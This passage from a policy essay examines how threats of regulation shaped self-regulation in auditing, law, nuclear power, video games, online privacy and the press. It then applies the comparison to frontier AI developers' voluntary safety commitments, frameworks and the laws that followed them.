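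Some of this may be sensible. A former board member, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that inspectors often marked down audits for missing paperwork even when the auditor had reached the right conclusion. The article cites deficiency rates that rose during a decade when fewer companies had to correct their accounts. It also says that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms. In line with this criticism, the new plan gives more attention to firms' quality control systems and to serious violations. But a system can look sound while particular audits fail, which was the weakness of Andersen's last peer review.

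The latest inspection results are hard to interpret. Among the four largest firms, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, asks whether audits improved that much or the regulator became more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17%, and Kramer estimates the odds that the overall fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000.

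Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the draft reports, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The PCAOB had also published a staff study the previous year to explain a smaller improvement. A change in which audits the inspectors selected could explain part of the fall in findings, and the firms were already improving before the new board arrived.

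Falling deficiency counts were not a reliable sign of safety under self-regulation either. Löhlein collects studies in which the average number of weaknesses in clean peer review reports fell from 3.06 in the early and mid-1980s to 1.04 around the time of Enron. The samples differ, but firms had evidently become better at passing reviews, and this did not prevent the scandals of 2001 and 2002. Corrections to published accounts take years to appear, but they would be a better check on the recent results because neither the inspectors nor their board decides how many there are.

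### When a takeover can be reversed

Most of the economic models assume that regulation, once imposed, is permanent. If a profession expects to escape regulation later, it has less reason to make sacrifices now to avoid it. Suppose regulation costs each firm 10 a year. At the earlier discount factor of 0.9, permanent regulation costs 100 in today's terms. If there is a 20% chance each year that the government will repeal it, the cost falls to about 36.

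In the earlier example, each of the ten firms paid 10 for joint restraint and gained 40. With repeal this likely, the gain falls to about 14. If the annual chance of repeal rises to 35%, restraint is no longer worthwhile even for the group as a whole. Firms may also find it cheaper to lobby for repeal after a takeover than to reform before one.

The American case is a milder version of this. The 2025 bill would have moved audit oversight to another public body without restoring peer review for auditors of public companies, so auditors had little prospect of regaining full self-regulation. But the SEC could change how demanding the existing regulator was within months, through appointments and funding. How much a profession would lose from a takeover depends on how strict the regulator will be in ten or twenty years, which is hard to infer from a threat made today.

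The reversal could eventually provide new evidence on whether public inspection caused the gains that Gipper and colleagues measured. If it did, a weaker inspector should make accounts less credible, and investors should respond less to earnings news. If the gains persist, either firms have made lasting changes to how they work or other pressures, such as lawsuits, are keeping standards up.

### The Legal Ombudsman and the return of delay

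The Legal Ombudsman opened in England and Wales in October 2010. It started without a backlog because the old complaints office finished its own cases. The profession still pays for complaints handling, through a levy and case fees, but no longer controls it.

The ombudsman differs from the Law Society's office that it replaced. The old office dealt with solicitors, whereas the ombudsman also deals with barristers and other lawyers. It considers poor service, while misconduct goes to the regulators. Clients must normally complain to their lawyer first and allow eight weeks for a reply, which keeps out many disputes that firms can settle themselves. The ombudsman can order compensation of up to £50,000, more than three times the old office's limit, so the cases that reach it may be harder fought.

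A decade later, complaints were again being delayed. By early 2022 more than 5,000 people were waiting for the ombudsman to start investigating their complaints, and many waited for over a year. By comparison, the Law Society's office had 5,006 unresolved cases when the Commissioner's oversight ended, including those its staff were already handling. The pandemic worsened the delays, but the queue was already growing before it, and the ombudsman had trouble recruiting and keeping investigators.

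The queue later shrank as staff settled more of the simpler complaints early. From April 2023 the ombudsman also cut the time clients had to bring a complaint from up to six years to one. A shorter time limit reduces the caseload even if complaint handling does not improve, so the size of the queue is again an imperfect measure.

Whether public control looks like an improvement depends on the starting point. In 1999 the Law Society had over 17,000 unresolved cases, and the ombudsman's backlog has never come close to that. But by 2009, under the Commissioner, the old office was faster than the ombudsman would be at its worst. The ombudsman's later backlog also suggests that lawyers' control was not the only cause of the earlier ones, since any complaints body will fall behind if it has too few trained staff when demand rises.

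Clementi objected that clients might never trust lawyers to handle complaints about lawyers. Even a slow ombudsman meets that objection, but a client who waited a year in 2022 might reasonably have preferred a quicker decision from a less independent office.

### Supervising the solicitors' regulator

The takeover of the rest of solicitors' regulation was only partial. Solicitors' fees still fund the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), although it became a separate company from the Law Society in 2021. The Legal Services Board supervises the SRA and can set it targets, issue binding directions, censure it publicly or fine it. As a last resort, the Board can recommend that the government remove a regulator's powers.

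The collapse of Axiom Ince tested this arrangement. The firm had grown quickly by buying larger rivals that were in trouble. In October 2023 the SRA closed it after discovering that more than £60 million of clients' money was missing. The Board commissioned an independent review from the law firm Carson McDowell, which concluded in October 2024 that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently and had missed chances to intervene sooner. In 2025 the Board issued binding directions to the SRA. A second review that year found that the SRA had also been slow to act on warnings about SSB, a Sheffield firm that failed.

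The Board could establish what had gone wrong and order changes only after clients had lost their money. It could read the SRA's policies and performance reports but, like the overseers of American peer review, could not easily see the work behind them, such as whether an inspector visiting a firm had checked the client account balance with the bank.

Two failures are too few to judge how well roughly 9,000 law firms are supervised, and a determined fraudster can deceive a competent regulator. Solicitors also stole from clients when the Law Society regulated them. A fair comparison would measure the client money lost each year before and after the reforms, adjusted for how much solicitors held and for the growth of large firms built by acquisition.

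## Cases in which self-regulation survived the threat

Solicitors and American auditors both lost powers, so studying them alone would leave out cases in which self-regulation survived. The five industries below also faced threats of regulation, but the state left self-regulation in place in four of them and dropped its plan for a stronger regulator of British auditors. Conduct appears to have improved among American nuclear operators and sellers of video games. The threat faded in online privacy, the British press and British auditing, where results were more mixed.

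### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, already licensed and inspected American plants, so the utilities that ran them faced stricter regulation rather than the loss of an existing power to regulate themselves. The NRC stopped licensing new plants for a time. In October the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that a new agency set strict standards. It added that compliance alone would not guarantee safety, and that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

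The utilities took the danger seriously enough to announce a body of their own that summer, before the commission reported. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December. It sends teams of its staff and experts from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. The inspection reports are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives meet in a closed session to see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

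INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) pointed out, and some of them resisted it at first. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, members challenged INPO for five years before a review by senior executives gave it more authority. INPO could take a complaint to a utility's board, and its ratings affected insurance premiums.

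INPO also had the NRC's backing. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the managers for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives left.

The utilities also shared liability under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's own insurance covered. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that this "created a suicide pact" and that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. But in 1979 an owner's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which seems too little to explain such a quick response. Rees's broader explanation, in *Hostages of Each Other*, is that industry leaders believed a disaster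 at one plant would badly damage them all. An executive told Claims Journal, "We sink or swim together" (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

Although INPO's reports were closed to outsiders, the number of reactor shutdowns was not. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one in 1990. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, since the NRC ordered many safety changes after the accident and stationed inspectors at the plants. Competition in electricity markets later gave owners another reason to keep reactors running.

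INPO's work did forestall some regulation. According to the National Academies, the NRC considered stricter rules in the early 1980s, while the industry took charge of operator training and other management issues. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on the industry's training programme instead of writing a rule. It wrote one in 1993, after a court held that Congress had required it to.

Public attention moved on, but the NRC and INPO kept inspecting. Both still missed serious problems. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. To critics, INPO's success also meant that the NRC was regulating less. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a group that investigates government misconduct, quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry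 to regulate itself". The current chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

### American video game ratings

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later they introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, but made clear they would drop it if the industry produced an acceptable system. The companies, which had promised a rating system on the day of the first hearing, believed them. They had set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) by September 1994, and the bill went no further.

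The ratings told parents what was in a game but did not stop shops from selling it to children. Nobody measured these sales nationally until after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School. On 1 June that year, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC goes undercover to study ratings enforcement* (2013), President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to study the marketing of violent entertainment. In 2000, six years after the industry had satisfied the Senate, the FTC sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated M, for players aged 17 and over, and 85% of them succeeded. A retailers' representative recalls in Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* that the industry was "unpleasantly surprised".

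The FTC reported that the rate fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in the winter of 2005–06. It also tested whether children could buy music CDs with an explicit-content warning and cinema tickets for R-rated films, which under-17s may see only with an adult. The table shows the percentage of children who could buy each product.

| Survey | M-rated games | Explicit CDs | R-rated film tickets |
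|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 85% | 46% |
| 2009 | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 64% | 33% |
| 2012 | 13% | 47% | 24% |

Sales of games and CDs to children started at the same level, often in the same shops, but sales of games fell much faster. In 2010–11, Target sold games to 8% of the children and explicit CDs to 77%, according to the FTC. A general tightening of shops' age checks would not produce such a gap.

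The games industry differed from the music industry in ways that could explain this. In 2005, several states, including Illinois, Michigan and California, passed laws against selling violent games to minors, so retailers had a specific reason to fear regulation. The FTC (2009) told Congress that the ESRB had also formed a council of retailers, whose members had to accept undercover checks twice a year. Unlike game ratings, the warning labels on music gave no age limit.

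Naming the retailers in the published results may also have helped. Toys "R" Us sold games to 44% of the children in the 2009 survey, far more than any other large chain, and to 10% in the next survey. Part of that fall could be chance, since the later figure is based on 31 visits.

Courts blocked the state laws one after another, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's on free speech grounds. That largely removed the threat, yet the FTC found the rate unchanged at 13% in the spring of 2012. This suggests that age checks had become routine, but the evidence is a single survey taken within a year of the judgment. The FTC's published series ends there, and players have since moved to downloads, which cannot be tested by sending children into shops.

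### Online privacy from 1998 to 2001

The FTC was also trying to get websites to protect personal information. In 1998 it surveyed about 1,400 sites and found that only 14% of a broad sample of commercial sites told visitors anything about how they used such information. That July its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that new legislation would be necessary unless the industry was regulating itself effectively by the end of the year.

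Companies had good reason to believe the threat of regulation, because Congress passed a law on children's data in October 1998. About 50 companies and associations had formed the Online Privacy Alliance to promote common guidelines, and two programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnline, awarded seals to websites with approved policies. IBM, a large advertiser, said it would stop advertising on sites without a privacy policy.

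By 2000, 88% of sites in the FTC's random sample had posted some kind of privacy statement, up from 14% in the 1998 sample. This comparison exaggerates the rise because the 1998 sample included many more small sites. Among the busiest sites, which are easier to compare, the proportion rose from 71% to 100%.

The FTC also checked whether sites' statements covered four principles: telling visitors what data the site collected, giving them a choice about how it was used, letting them see their own data, and keeping it secure. Only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the busiest sites covered all four at least in part. The surveyors read only the policies, so they could not see what companies did with the data.

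In May 2000 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress did not pass one. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to legislate and that the FTC would concentrate on enforcing existing law.

Several industry programmes then shrank or closed. The Network Advertising Initiative, whose members tracked people across websites and had promised to let them opt out, began with about a dozen companies and had two by 2003. A group of companies that sold personal records ended its programme in 2001. Gellman and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, collected these cases in *Many Failures* (2011) and noted that membership of the advertising programme recovered once the FTC returned to the subject. TRUSTe survived, but in 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013.

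The websites themselves did not abandon their policies. In December 2001 the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, repeated most of the FTC's survey. Among the busiest sites, 84% collected personal information, down from 96% in 2000, and more gave visitors a choice about sharing it. The collapse of many internet companies had reduced online advertising, which may explain some of this change. The FTC could also sue a company for breaking a promise in its published privacy statement, whereas a company that left a voluntary programme faced no similar penalty.

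### The British press

In December 1989 David Mellor, a Home Office minister, said that the popular press was "drinking in the last chance saloon". Newspapers had been publishing intimate details of people's lives, and the Press Council, their self-regulatory body, had done little about it. In June 1990 a committee under David Calcutt, a barrister, recommended giving the newspapers 18 months to show that a new body could work, and replacing it with a statutory tribunal if it failed.

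The newspapers believed this enough to agree a code of practice and open the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in January 1991. Two years later Calcutt reviewed its work, concluded that it was not an effective regulator and recommended the tribunal. Ministers hesitated and formally rejected the idea in 1995, so the press kept its self-regulation even though it had failed the test Calcutt had set.

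Calcutt's deadline resembled the solicitors' 1999 targets but came with no numerical targets. The PCC's figures covered complaints and how it resolved them, so they left out intrusions that the victims did not know about. In 2006 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported that one private detective's records identified 305 journalists as customers for personal information, much of it apparently obtained illegally. A *News of the World* reporter and another detective went to prison in 2007 for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC, which could not compel anyone to give evidence, reported in 2009 that it had found no sign that the practice was continuing. It withdrew that report in 2011, after *The Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl.

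The PCC could not fine anyone either, and publishers could leave. The owner of the *Daily Express* stopped taking part in January 2011.

The scandal led to an inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson, who recommended in November 2012 that the press keep regulating itself through a body that met standards set out in law. Parliament encouraged this with an unusual kind of reserve power, section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Once ministers brought the section into force, a newspaper outside an approved regulator would usually have to pay both sides' legal costs when someone sued it, even if it won.

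Most British national newspapers joined a new body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which did not apply for official approval. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systematic failings, but imposed no fines in its first ten years. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which could have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay their opponents' legal costs even when they won, never took effect. The government announced in 2018 that it would repeal the section, and Parliament did so in the Media Act 2024.

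Álvarez Ugarte argues that formal steps towards a rule make a threat more effective because they show greater commitment. Parliament had already enacted Section 40, yet the newspapers correctly judged that ministers would not use it. Politicians depend on newspapers for coverage, and Leveson concluded that they had been too close to the press for decades. Newspapers also had a respectable argument that an innocent publisher should not have to pay for refusing to join a regulator approved under a state scheme.

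Voicemail hacking seems to have stopped, but the arrests, prison sentences and large damages claims explain this more simply than 35 years of warnings about regulation do.

### British auditors after Carillion

The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, soon after its auditors had approved its accounts. British auditors were only partly self-regulating by then. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), an independent body, inspected the audits of large companies, and the profession's own institutes inspected those of most others.

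*Independent review of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) 2018* (Kingman, 2018) made 83 recommendations and proposed replacing the FRC with a statutory regulator. The business secretary promised to do so, according to Board Agenda. In 2019 the competition authority proposed requiring the four largest audit firms to run audit separately from consulting and other services. The government said in 2022 that it would legislate for this and take a reserve power to break the firms up completely.

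The Big Four audit firms agreed to the milder, operational separation without waiting for legislation. The FRC asked them in July 2020 to complete it by June 2024, and they submitted their plans in October 2020. Each firm set up an audit board with a majority of independent members, published separate accounts for its audit practice and stopped subsidies between audit and the rest of the business. The FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) confirmed that all four had met the deadline. It described the scheme, fairly accurately, as one that "required" them "to voluntarily split" their practices.

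Separation was a substantial concession, but it is hard to tell how much it improved audits. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) gives the percentage of inspected audits that needed no more than limited improvements.

| Inspection year | Six largest firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 74% | 22% |
| 2022–23 | 76% | 38% |
| 2023–24 | 74% | 21% |
| 2024–25 | 86% | 38% |
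| 2025–26 | 83% | 46% |

The large firms' results hardly changed for three years and then rose as separation was finishing, which fits the idea that separation helped. But the smaller firms, which did not have to separate, also improved. Their figures are unreliable, though, because the FRC inspects few of their audits and a different mix of firms each year. In 2025–26 it inspected only 13 of their audits, of which six (46%) were good. The six largest firms also include BDO, which was not part of the scheme. Only 50% of BDO's inspected audits were good, compared with at least 89% at each of the big four.

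*What is Operational Separation?* (2026), from the auditing research institute CPIA, concludes from interviews with firms and their independent board members that separation helped. It acknowledges that the effect is hard to isolate, because the firms were also investing in quality and adopting a new standard for managing it, and the FRC had changed how it supervised and punished them.

Meanwhile, the Conservative government shelved the bill in November 2023 and Labour revived it in 2024, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. In January 2026 the government dropped it. McDougall (2026) gave three reasons in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*: the cost to business, a shortage of parliamentary time, and progress since Carillion that had made major reform "less pressing than it was". Forestalling may therefore have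 worked, although a government trying to cut costs for business might have dropped the bill anyway.

ICAEW, the auditors' own professional body, was disappointed when the government abandoned the Audit Reform Bill. The bill would also have held company directors to account for their reporting, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026), so it threatened the auditors' clients as well as the auditors. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reported warnings from investor and business groups that more companies would collapse without notice.

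Policy has since moved further from regulation. A consultation that closed on 30 November 2026 included a proposal to exempt more companies from audit (Umesh, 2026, *UK consultation considers wider audit exemption for medium-sized firms*). Letters released three days earlier showed that the Treasury had also decided against statutory regulation of actuaries, whom the FRC oversees by agreement (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*). McDougall still intends to give the FRC a proper legal basis when Parliament has time. The FRC continues to punish firms under its existing powers, and in October it fined Deloitte £6.05 million over audits of the transport company Go-Ahead (Umesh, 2026, *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses*). Inspections over the next few years will show whether audit quality lasts without the bill.

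### Conditions that may have mattered

Five chosen cases can suggest conditions for success but not prove them. Four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of those. The entries below are also judgements made after the outcomes were known.

| Case | Could outsiders measure conduct? | Did one member's failure hurt all? | Could the body punish members? | How long did the threat last? |
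|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Partly, through shutdowns and output | Yes | Yes, through boards and insurers | From 1979, with a permanent regulator |
| Video games | Yes, from 2000 | Somewhat | Publishers yes, shops less so | 1993 to 2011, with gaps |
| Online privacy | Policies yes, use of data no | Little | Barely, since members could leave | 1998 to 2001 |
| British press | Hardly | Little until 2011 | Barely | 1989 to 2024, with long gaps |
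| British auditors | Yes, through inspections | Somewhat | The FRC could | 2018 to 2026, with a gap |

Measurement is the best-supported explanation, because the evidence includes changes within cases as well as differences between them. The Senate's threat led the industry to create game ratings in 1994, but in 2000 shops were still selling M-rated games to most children who tried to buy them. Those sales fell only after the FTC began to count them. Websites improved the privacy statements that surveyors could read, but much less is known about what they did with the data. Measurement was not enough by itself, however. The FTC tested music shops in the same way, and for a decade they improved far less.

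The length of the threat explains little. Newspapers were warned on and off for 35 years, longer than any other industry here except possibly the nuclear operators, and learned that ministers would not act. Regular inspection seems to have mattered more than repeated warnings. The nuclear operators had a public regulator that could close a plant at any time. In 2010 a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore oil drilling. Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

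A self-regulatory body's power to punish members depended largely on what they would lose by leaving. A utility outside INPO would have struggled to get insurance, and a publisher without an ESRB rating could not sell games on the main consoles or through most large shops. The owner of the *Daily Express* and the online advertisers lost little by leaving their programmes. American peer review had a similar weakness, because an audit firm that lost its membership could still audit public companies.

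The role of shared damage is harder to assess, because only the nuclear industry clearly had it. When the *News of the World* closed, by contrast, its rivals gained readers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm where accidents are catastrophic and do not arise from customers' use of a product, because market pressure is weakest there. A reactor accident fits that description much better than a bad audit or an intrusive news story does.

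The cost of restraint may explain the results as well as any of these conditions. A reactor that seldom shuts down earns more money, and a shop loses little by refusing to sell a few games to children. Tabloids and online advertisers made their money from the intrusions officials wanted them to stop. The basic economic model predicts better results where restraint costs less, even if measurement, punishment and shared damage are identical.

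## What frontier AI developers have done under changing legal threats

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have faced possible regulation in Washington, Brussels, California and New York. The threat has grown in some of these places and receded in others. Under President Biden, the White House said it would seek legislation. Under President Trump, it has tried to stop the states from legislating but has also used existing powers to hold back particular models. These changes allow a rough comparison of what developers did as a threat grew and as it faded.

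| Date | Legal threat | Developer conduct |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | White House summons chief executives and says it will seek legislation | Seven companies accept eight voluntary commitments |
| September–December 2023 | Executive order requires reports on the largest models | Eight more companies sign; Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first frameworks |
| February–September 2024 | California passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it; EU AI Act enters into force | Google DeepMind publishes a framework; 16 companies sign commitments in Seoul |
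| January–February 2025 | Trump revokes the executive order | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks |
| April–August 2025 | House votes to block state AI laws but the Senate refuses; EU duties begin | OpenAI makes some safeguards depend on rivals; most leading developers sign the EU code, but Meta refuses |
| September–December 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act; Trump orders federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws | Google DeepMind extends its framework; Anthropic supports SB 53 |
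| January–February 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic drops its promise to pause unilaterally |
| June–August 2026 | Commerce Department suspends an Anthropic model; EU gains power to fine | Five developers have fuller frameworks, but four have weakened pause pledges |
| September–October 2026 | White House says that laws "may make sense" over time | Six companies sign the White House Accord; Anthropic gives outside assessors broad access |
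| November–December 2026 | Task force agrees dates with the companies; RAISE Act due to take effect on 1 January | OpenAI admits four assessors; the six companies agree to hire auditors |

### Promises made before any law

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them that the administration might support new laws. In July those companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments, including to test models for dangerous behaviour before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). They said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House was already preparing an executive order, so the companies could expect some rules whatever they did.

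Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out safety levels modelled on those used in biological laboratories. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause the training of more powerful models if a model became capable enough for the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

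The threat of American legislation is a fairly weak explanation for these first frameworks, because Congress was not close to requiring them. Anthropic had presented itself as a safety-focused company from the start. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and ChatGPT had made the dangers of AI a public issue.

At another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. This promise was much stronger than those of 2023, but the companies would choose the thresholds themselves and judge whether they had crossed them.

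By then California was considering SB 1047, the first American bill that seriously threatened to bind frontier developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

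Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, even though American legal threats had receded by then. This suggests that those threats were not the main reason for publishing. The companies had promised several governments that they would publish by the deadline, and outsiders could easily see who had done so. European law may also have contributed, since the AI Act was already in force and its duties for developers would begin that August.

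Twelve of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments published frameworks. These frameworks score from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Low scores are partly expected because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most developers could have promised much more without inventing new practices. Many commitments are also so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had broken them.

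### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

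Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. It was also unclear which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so on a literal reading, a company whose models remained less powerful had promised nothing about them.

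High scores are just as hard to interpret, because the study has no comparable scores from before the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had published the results of outside experts' tests of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would arrange such tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from public information whether companies changed their conduct because of the commitments. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments, and the study recommends that future ones be precise, suited to each kind of company and publicly verifiable.

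### When publishing became a legal duty

In 2025, laws began to require much of what developers had been doing voluntarily. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that offers developers a simpler way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework for severe risks and follow it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty, but the Act still applies to Meta.

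Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require outside audits or set how strict a framework must be. A developer may weaken its rules if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

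The clearest sign that developers changed in anticipation of regulation comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The content of the frameworks also fits this explanation. The EU code named four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Two months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework and expanded its coverage of misaligned models. Models were also becoming more capable, which gave developers reason to cover more dangers, but capability alone does not explain why Google DeepMind added manipulation when it did.

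Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to remove the threat of regulation by the states. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the same budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Companies can use such spending, like the drug companies' donations in 1993, as an alternative to restraining themselves.

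Congress has offered little to replace the state laws. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. A year later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse. Any bill still pending will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

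### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 and dropped the earlier versions' promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors were doing. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the strictest measures in the second group. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

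Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as non-binding, and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts would review the reports in some circumstances, with little or nothing redacted.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. Tests had proved less conclusive than it had hoped in 2023. A model might know enough biology that a quick test could not rule out danger, for example, but a laboratory study thorough enough to settle the matter could take so long that more powerful models would be available before it finished. Without government help, a single company might also be unable to reach the highest level of security the old policy envisaged. Anthropic had hoped that its framework would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and governments to turn them into law. Rivals had done so to some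 extent, but the American government now put competitiveness and growth first. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine the change suggested that methods for assessing and controlling risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat by leading developers a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its decision.

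If a careful developer pauses and a less careful one takes its place, the pause may achieve little. But Anthropic knew this was possible when it made its promise to pause. A commitment made in advance is meant to hold when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic gave this one up as its models were approaching the levels where a pause might have been necessary. It could do so because no one else could enforce the promise.

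Anthropic's reasons are useful evidence about regulatory threats because they link weaker restraint to the lack of federal regulation. This resembles the relapse after ministers let the solicitors' deadline pass. But Anthropic was also explaining an unpopular decision, and slow governments are convenient to blame. Competition was probably more important, since it would have made a unilateral pause damaging even if Congress had been drafting a law, unless that law would also have stopped competitors.

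SB 53 may also have had an unintended effect. Once a state can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic revised its framework less than eight weeks after the law took effect, though it did not cite the risk of penalties as a reason. OpenAI had loosened its framework the previous April, before SB 53 was in its final form. That revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

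### What the 2026 index found

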